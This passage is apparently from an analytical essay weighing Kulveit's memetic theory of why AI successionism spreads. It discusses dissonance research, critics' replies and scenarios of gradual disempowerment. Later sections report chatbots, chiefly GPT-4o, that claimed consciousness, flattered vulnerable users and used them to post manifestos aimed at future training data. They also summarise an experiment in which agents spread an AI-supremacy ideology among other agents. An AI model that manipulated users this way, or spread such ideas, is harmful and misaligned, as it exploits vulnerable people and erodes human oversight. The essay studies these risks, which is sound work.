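Tao Lin, a researcher on Anthropic's safeguards team, fits Kulveit's explanation even less well. In an interview that Teslo describes, he said that nearly everyone would become permanently unemployable and that "people should be angry at me and everyone else developing AI". The anger did not worry him, because he lives in a bubble and will not meet those people. Kulveit assumes that almost nobody sees themselves as a villain, but Lin comes close to seeing himself as one and copes through his distance from the people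 who would be angry.

A LessWrong commenter compared AI with death, which people usually cope with by accepting that it is inevitable, avoiding the subject, or deciding that it gives life meaning. The commenter noticed that Kulveit had concentrated on the positive story, though in the commenter's own experience acceptance seemed the most likely response. Another commenter argued that accepting death is not a distortion, because death really is coming.

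Kulveit's theory can account for resignation, because he lists inevitability among the old ideas that successionism reuses, and believing in inevitability excuses the individual engineer. But the theory then fits people who see themselves as heroes and people who are resigned equally well, so it predicts less than he suggests. Teslo has also said, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, that some developers want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop themselves. These developers seem to be living with the tension rather than explaining it away.

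### Is dissonance the right mechanism?

Some successionists may never have felt the discomfort. One commenter who agreed with most of the essay thought Kulveit was assuming that others feel as he does. In the commenter's view, successionists trust progress so much that they never seriously consider the downsides, and so never feel the fear or sadness. If so, the habit of equating progress with good prevents the tension that Kulveit thinks it helps cause.

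A defender of Kulveit's account could argue that people avoid a thought because it would hurt. That does happen, but from outside it looks the same as lack of interest. Evidence that people were distressed before they adopted the view, such as old messages or diaries, would help to distinguish the two. Without it, the account fits someone like Teslo's developer, who says he fears that everyone might die, better than a cheerful accelerationist.

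One commenter suggested that successionists may also have reasoned their way to their conclusion. Some philosophers hold that a belief is well founded when a reliable process produced it. The commenter worried that critics could dismiss nearly any belief by explaining it entirely by the comfort it brings, without asking whether its holders also reasoned reliably. Another participant replied that this rules out comfort as an explanation of everything, but not in particular cases where relief was more useful than accuracy.

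Kulveit answered that the arguments lack support among philosophers and that people with some competence in philosophy see clear mistakes in them. He guesses that rigorous thought about the future usually leads to some mixture of transhumanism (the hope of improving human nature through technology), respect for unsolved questions in ethics, and the view that AI matters a great deal. He cites no survey of philosophers, and even if he is right about them, engineers may still have found the arguments convincing. His answer is also weaker against handover, where the usual argument is that every alternative looks worse. Someone can reach that conclusion by comparing plans, as Mowshowitz does, and still hate it.

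Kulveit may not need dissonance to explain why people accept replacement. The LessWrong editor who thought Kulveit had confused predictions with wishes also wondered how much of the essay would survive without memetics, as a study of motivated reasoning, and guessed that some of it would. Motivated reasoners examine unwelcome conclusions harder than welcome ones. An engineer who wants to keep a well-paid job could find reasons to stay this way, with no conflict between layers of a brain model and no ideology to copy. Memetics adds an explanation of why so many people arrive at the same reasons, which is that a worried engineer can adopt a justification colleagues have already refined.

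Experiments give another reason to be cautious about dissonance. In the classic design, researchers get people to argue against their own opinion, then measure whether it has changed. According to the theory, it should change more in people who felt free to refuse, because they can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. One group wrote an essay against their own view after the researchers stressed that they had a choice, a second did so with little choice, and a third freely wrote about something neutral.

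Freedom to refuse made no significant difference. But people who argued against their own view ended up closer to the position they defended than those who wrote the neutral essay did. They may have persuaded themselves while looking for arguments.

The replication matters for the builder's dilemma, which depends on engineers choosing their work. It does not refute dissonance theory as a whole, and writing a short essay is very different from pursuing a career. But Kulveit's mechanism now has less support than the theory's fame suggests. His prediction could still be right without the mechanism. Staff at AI companies spend years explaining to recruits, investors and relatives why their work is good. If arguing for a position is enough to move people towards it, these staff would gradually become more convinced that their work is good, whether or not they felt guilty about it.

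### The same argument about fear of AI

The AI researcher Richard Ngo considers memetic forces powerful and underrated, but he downvoted the essay, objecting that Kulveit had tied a general account of how ideologies spread to an attack on one of them. He compared this to an introduction to cognitive bias that kept using Republicans as its example, which would lose half the readers who might learn from it. He also considers it bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments. He wanted three posts: a neutral one on the mechanics, then one arguing against successionism, and only then one on why it spreads. Ngo admitted to a similar mistake in one of his own posts, which used a discussion of "wokeness" to introduce a general idea about power. He had since become reluctant to share it.

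He added that someone could write much the same essay about AI safety, and some of the comments could be used in it. The LessWrong editor wondered whether believing that doom is very likely might be comfortable, because further bad news then hurts less and a person can fight for dignity without feeling that the fate of the cosmos depends on them. Another commenter cited the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that people enjoy having a secret insight with enormous stakes, and argued that neither explanation looks more convincing unless one already knows which belief is false.

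That goes slightly too far, because successionism and the belief that AI is likely to cause catastrophe offer different comforts. Both let people see themselves as heroes, but only successionism promises a good future, and believing in a high risk of catastrophe makes the dread worse for most people. Kulveit's mechanism therefore helps successionism spread more than it helps fear of AI. That fear could still spread for social reasons, for instance in a community where people gain respect by taking the danger seriously.

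Kulveit conceded part of this. He said he had overlapping concerns about what he calls the doom memeplex and many notes on it, but nothing close to a draft, and that good posts on it for LessWrong readers already existed. He defended his use of a case study, arguing that readers tend not to see the point of a purely abstract explanation, but accepted as "valid criticism" that he could have used several examples. He had explained in the essay that he left the counter-arguments to an appendix and concentrated on defences against successionism's spread because he thinks it spreads more by relieving dissonance than by being true. One reader also saw no need for three posts, because people had already written a great deal about the other topics.

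Ngo also described the essay as a new weapon in a contest between two camps, and the comments support that description. One reader condensed the appendix into slogans such as "IQ before AI" and "AI Replacement is Literally Fascism", then saw Ngo's comment and felt bad about "manufacturing ammunition". Another replied that survival requires winning, which requires ammunition. Even if that is right, such slogans will not help anyone judge whether successionism is true.

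### A weak antibody

Kulveit hopes that awareness of the process can act as a "weak antibody". He suggests that people pause when they meet a surprisingly elegant way out of the tension around AI, especially one that makes them heroes. He also recommends going out into nature and sitting with that tension. For society, he wants "pro-human ideologies" that can survive progress in AI. He argues that defences that depend on AI being incapable will fail as it improves. He also considers flat denials that AIs could matter morally unsound, and expects AIs to oppose them by arguing on their own behalf.

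Kulveit remarked in his reply to Ngo that a memetic explanation tends to weaken almost any ideology, which is a problem for using one as an antibody to successionism. Suppose a reader gives successionism a 20% chance of being right and thinks it 80% likely that AI poses a grave danger. On learning that both beliefs are comforting, the reader halves the odds on each. Successionism falls to about 11% and the danger to about 67%. If successionism is false and the danger is real, the reader has become more accurate about successionism but less accurate about the danger.

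Knowing that a belief is comforting is little help in judging whether it is true, but it is a reason to treat the belief's popularity as weaker evidence. If ten colleagues accept successionism, and eight of them would have accepted it for the relief alone, their agreement should persuade a newcomer much less than ten independent judgements would. The arguments still have to be examined one by one.

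Kulveit's warning sign also misses some of the people it is meant for. An engineer who quits to warn the world would trigger it, since she has become the hero of her own story, but the developer who told Teslo he could see no other option would not. One commenter preferred to make people more comfortable with not knowing, so that they would feel less need to accept the first available answer. Like Kulveit's suggestion to sit with the feeling, this lowers the pressure without pushing anyone towards or away from a particular belief, so it doesn't tend to weaken true ideas along with false ones, as the antibody does.

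## When AI systems spread the ideas themselves

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit adds that ideas can now spread through language models, the systems behind chatbots, as well as through people. A chatbot can take on a persona that expresses beliefs, argues for them and sometimes persuades its user to act on them. Whatever makes such personas persist will therefore affect which ideas people hear about AI.

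Kulveit sees two opposing pressures on AI characters. In unmoderated conversations, the characters that last are the ones people grow attached to and want to protect. Claiming to be conscious, acting as a friend and seeming to need help all encourage that attachment. AI companies, however, select for characters that seem harmless, and often instruct them to deny being conscious and to appear content with serving people. Kulveit places Anthropic's Claude models of 2025 in between, because they treated succession as possible in theory while stressing the protection of humans.

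Neither pressure favours a chatbot that openly tells its user that machines should replace humanity, because few people would grow fond of it and no company would want to sell it. Kulveit expects softer messages about partnership between humans and AI, cosmic evolution or the moral claims of AIs. He admits that the overall effect is unclear, but thinks these messages will help the successionist ideas that overlap with them. The overlap is only partial, since someone can want legal protection for AIs and still want humans to run the world.

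Remarks by two testers in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, illustrate both pressures. One noted that OpenAI's GPT-4o claimed consciousness at one point and told the user to "stay with me". The other found that its successor, GPT-5, calmed the user's more delusional impulses and avoided claiming consciousness. These are single observations, so they don't show how often the models behaved this way.

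### The spiral personas

Kulveit's example is a kind of AI character that appeared in 2025 and often talked about "the Spiral", a symbol of AI unity, self-awareness and growth. The fullest early account is Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). Lopez searched by hand through hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, without AI help in case a model sabotaged the work. Lopez found almost no cases from before January 2025. They became common at the start of April, and the great majority had begun with GPT-4o. Lopez suspects that a 27 March update caused the surge, rather than the notoriously flattering version OpenAI released on 28 April, because the surge started before that release.

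In a typical case, a user reported that their chatbot had "awakened" and began posting on its behalf. The two signed their posts together, and the user gradually stopped posting about their earlier interests. Many pairs then started a project, such as an online community, a campaign for AI rights, or short texts that could bring out the same kind of character in other people's chatbots. They also wrote manifestos, many of which were explicitly meant to get Spiral ideas into the training data of later models.

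The content was closer to Kulveit's softer messages than to successionism. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* (2026), a follow-up by Lopez, reproduces one list of rights that includes existence, memory and freedom from servitude, and another that includes an assurance that AIs do not need rights "to overthrow you". A few characters did write plans for a successor to present civilisation, which Lopez found silly. Kulveit's essay mentions the spiral pattern and was published a month after Lopez's post, so the case illustrates his claim but cannot count as a successful prediction.

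Lopez thinks many of the users felt hopeful about a coming new era, and that the chatbots had inflated their sense of importance by making them feel special for joining it early. This is close to the hero's story that Kulveit thinks people want. But few of these users can have felt the builder's dilemma. They included grandmothers, teenagers and homeless addicts as well as software developers, and the strongest predictors seemed to be heavy drug use, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism. So the story can evidently appeal to people who lack the tension that matters most in Kulveit's account.

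Lopez calls most of these characters parasitic, because they reinforced false beliefs and used their users to spread. One commenter compared this to describing Christianity as a text that infects its readers, without mentioning what Christians believe. Someone who thinks a conscious being is in trouble may well post strange texts to help it, out of misguided altruism. Another commenter answered that it doesn't matter whether the belief is true, because characters that claim to be sentient will spread better either way. The first replied that a theory still has to explain why they spread better, and any explanation will involve what people believe and care about. That seems right, and it applies equally to Kulveit, whose explanation is psychological.

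The phenomenon seems to have depended heavily on one model, GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew it in August 2025, but restored it within days after users campaigned for its return. The OpenAI employee roon remarked that GPT-4o had clearly written many of the messages he received. OpenAI (2026) explained that some paying users had needed more time to move their work to other models, and announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT permanently on 13 February 2026. Posts then fell sharply, according to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026). By March, about half of the accounts that CivAI tracked had stopped posting about the Spiral. Lopez roughly estimates that there were 10,000 cases at one point in 2025, and that about 30% of them led to a project.

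Lopez has since produced similar behaviour in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data ended in August 2024, too early for it to have learned about the Spiral from its followers. Different models may therefore arrive at the theme independently when a conversation turns to their own nature. There was also some copying, because users moved their characters from GPT-4o to Claude, Gemini and other models. But the similar posts are weaker evidence that an idea spread than their number suggests.

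In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas, a co-author of the paper on gradual disempowerment, says he thinks the underlying pattern of ideas is what spreads. He sees the character as more like a symptom, so even a sincerely kind character could belong to a harmful pattern. He also proposed a test of how strong the selection on these patterns is. If it is strong, he expects distinct variants by late 2026. Those that depend on a long private relationship should be fairly gentle, while those that only need a user to post something could do more harm. If everything still looks alike, that counts against strong selection. The evidence so far leans slightly against it. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (August 2026) described communities converging on the same imagery, with the spiral at the centre, although it draws partly on Lopez's earlier account. Douglas also warned that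 variants would take longer to appear if few people were involved.

### Ideas passed between AI agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, increasingly exchange messages with each other. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether ideas can spread among such agents with no human in between. In one setting, six agents shared a programming project. The researchers gave one agent an ideology to spread and allowed it only to send messages. At the end, an AI judge read each agent's notes and counted the agent as converted only if the notes clearly advocated the ideology.

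In the other setting, agents met in pairs, talked briefly and forgot the conversation except for what they had saved in files. Converts then met new agents, for up to ten rounds, so an idea had to survive repeated retelling.

The ideologies concerned the welfare of AIs, the welfare of whales, the supremacy of one country, and the supremacy of AI over humans. The two harmless ones generally spread more easily. In the programming team, AI supremacy persuaded agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, but none running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. More capable models were not always safer. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 to messages that asked for a specific action. Agents with work to do passed on the ideologies less, mostly because they got distracted. A short warning about ideas that spread themselves made agents almost immune.

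Some messages kept their ideology through many retellings, but others lost it. One version of AI supremacy turned into a plan to wait until humans had decided what they wanted. A message about AI rights lost its position on rights and kept only the practice of treating the next agent as if it mattered. In one comparison, agents passed on a diluted message about as readily as one that had kept its content.

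This result fits Kulveit's expectation that messages will soften. But he attributes the softening to users' attachment and companies' caution, whereas here the agents reworded the ideas and mixed them with their standing instructions to be helpful. The result also suggests that the ideas that spread best among AIs may have little to do with succession.

The messages often used the language of consciousness, resonance and echoes, as the spiral personas had. This language may help ideas spread a little. But it was about as common in untested messages as in successful ones, so most of it seems to come from how language models write about spreading ideas.

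The researchers, who all worked at Anthropic or held its fellowships, consider the threat real but limited. They planted every idea deliberately, in agents that had little else to think about. When they built a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, none of their messages spread well through posts alone. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts to spread such messages, but none was very successful. The study did not test people, so it cannot show whether ideas that spread well among agents would persuade humans.

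### An idea that outlives its believers

Kulveit's longer-term worry is that such exchanges will grow until culture no longer depends on people. The paper on gradual disempowerment argues that AI changes which ideas succeed, and that it also produces and tests new ones faster than societies can learn which are harmful. *Memetic Capture* describes the end point, where AI systems would have taken over making, selecting and passing on culture. Culture would no longer mainly serve people, and people would be unable to tell. Much of this could happen through ordinary conveniences, such as AI companions that replace the friends with whom people would otherwise work out their views.

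AI systems have already spread false ideas, in a harmless way, without a community of believers to keep those ideas alive. In May 2024, as Kulveit recounts in *Why you don't believe in Xhosa prophecies*, Google's AI suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off. The advice came from an eleven-year-old joke on Reddit. A journalist tried it and wrote about it, and AIs were soon citing the article to recommend an eighth of a cup. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* reports a similar case, in which academics invented an eye condition and posted two obviously bogus papers about it, and chatbots later told users that the condition was real.

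Kulveit's example of an idea that did terrible harm comes from the Xhosa people of southern Africa. In 1856, a young woman named Nongqawuse had a vision that the Xhosa should slaughter their herds and get rid of their grain. In return, the dead would come back to life with better animals and expel the British colonisers. A cattle disease was already spreading, which made the prophecy easier to believe. By Kulveit's figures, the Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and a year later about 40,000 people had starved. The survivors had to seek help from the colonisers. Nobody seems to believe the prophecy today, and Kulveit thinks this is because it destroyed the community that held it.

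Diseases face a similar limit, because one that kills its hosts too quickly has little time to infect anyone else. The limit disappears when a virus lives mainly in one species and only occasionally infects another, since deaths in the second species barely affect the virus's spread. Kulveit fears that humans could become the second species for ideas that spread mainly among AIs.

A simple formula from the study of epidemics, which Kulveit does not use, shows how the argument works:

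R = b / (m + h)

The average number of new carriers that each carrier produces is R = b/(m + h), where b is the rate of spread, m is the rate at which carriers are lost for ordinary reasons, and h is the additional rate of loss caused by harm. An idea spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below. For example, with invented monthly rates of b = 0.3 and m = 0.1, a carrier keeps a harmless idea (h = 0) for ten months on average, and R is 3. If h is 0.4, a carrier lasts only two months on average and R falls to 0.6. If AIs do the spreading, harm to people no longer removes carriers, so h becomes 0 and R returns to 3.

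That last step assumes that nobody reacts. If a company withdraws a model because it hurts people, the idea loses carriers. Under the formula, successionism never faced this limit, because believing in it does not kill anyone today. One commenter noted that people can see when a group suffers after adopting a belief, but they get no such warning when a belief is worldwide and does no immediate damage. For successionism, AI carriers would matter mainly because they raise b.

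### Would such ideas be harmful?

A commenter pointed out that the Xhosa now number more than nine million, which makes them a strange example in an argument about extinction. This does not refute Kulveit, because his argument only requires that the prophecy died out. But it shows that a people can recover from a ruinous belief, at least if enough of them survive it.

The same commenter objected that the argument would also predict a world culture as hostile as possible to the Xhosa, since most of the world's ideas can spread without any Xhosa carriers, and nobody expects that. Another reader replied that such ideas would merely be indifferent to the Xhosa. This is a fair defence of Kulveit, but it also limits what he has shown, because removing the penalty for harm gives harmful ideas no advantage over harmless ones. Once h has dropped out of the formula, both have an R of 3.

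Something else would have to make harmful ideas more likely to spread. Kulveit thinks the most likely danger is ideas that convince people to put resources into spreading them through AI, and those resources would help the ideas spread further. Douglas finds it unclear whether ideas that spread only among AIs would become harmful to people, but notes that many of the worst human pandemics came from animals. Those pandemics are a poor guide to how likely such harm is, because people hear about the few animal viruses that cause pandemics and not about the many that do nothing.

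Social media is a closer comparison. One commenter observed that it already spreads ideas whose believers need not be sane or powerful, and that this has not been an existential disaster. He guessed that mild versions of Kulveit's threat are likely, and that existentially bad versions have about a 10% chance of happening if people have AI advisers that do what their users intend.

### Losing the future by choice

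A reader who found the argument too abstract asked how things might actually go wrong. Kulveit replied with six possibilities:

- People come to believe that AIs are their rightful successors and give them resources.
- People agree to upload their minds to computers, with unclear results.
- People "merge" with AI in a way that leaves them as its puppets.
- People plug themselves into machines that keep them in a state of bliss, and stop caring about reality.
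- A culture shaped by AI gradually restricts people's freedom in order to prevent harm.
- An ideology claims to have solved morality and asks people to sacrifice resources for fairly random ends.

The reader found the list useful but did not think it described a special kind of crisis. In these scenarios, the police still protect property and elections still take place. Someone whom an AI persuades to give away their wealth has made a poor financial choice that differs only in degree from the many others people make.

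This argument is persuasive about individuals, but less so if almost everyone makes the same mistake at once and cannot undo it. A man who wastes his savings loses only his own money, but an electorate that gives AIs lasting control also decides for those who voted against it and for everyone born later. Elections would not prevent such a mistake, since, as Kulveit remarks, the Xhosa would have voted to kill the cattle.

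Another commenter argued that people with wealth and trustworthy AIs could protect themselves unless AI became extraordinarily persuasive. A reply cited the philosopher Will MacAskill, who is not superhumanly persuasive but whose ideas led many people to devote their money and careers to helping others. Wealth helps people pursue their goals but does not keep those goals from changing.

*Why do we need social singularity?* objects more broadly that gradual scenarios treat the public as onlookers. In the paper on gradual disempowerment, each change reinforces the next and meets little resistance. History suggests that people would resist. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. People who feel that something threatens their freedom often become more determined to defend it. The critique argues that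 AI will create both devoted supporters and militant opponents, and that even the expectation of very powerful AI could provoke a reaction strong enough to redirect or stop its development. On this view, disempowerment is still possible, but the path there would probably be much less smooth and differ between countries.

The campaign for GPT-4o is an early sign of the devoted supporters, and the American polls suggest that opponents would be easy to find. Kulveit can answer that people resist only the losses they notice, and that a change in culture could remove the wish to resist. This is hard to test, because contented people could be either well served or captured. *Memetic Capture* proposes tracking how much of a country's culture people still make, select and discuss with one another. A steady fall in that share could reveal a loss of human influence that opinion surveys would miss,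 though it would not prove that anyone had lost out.
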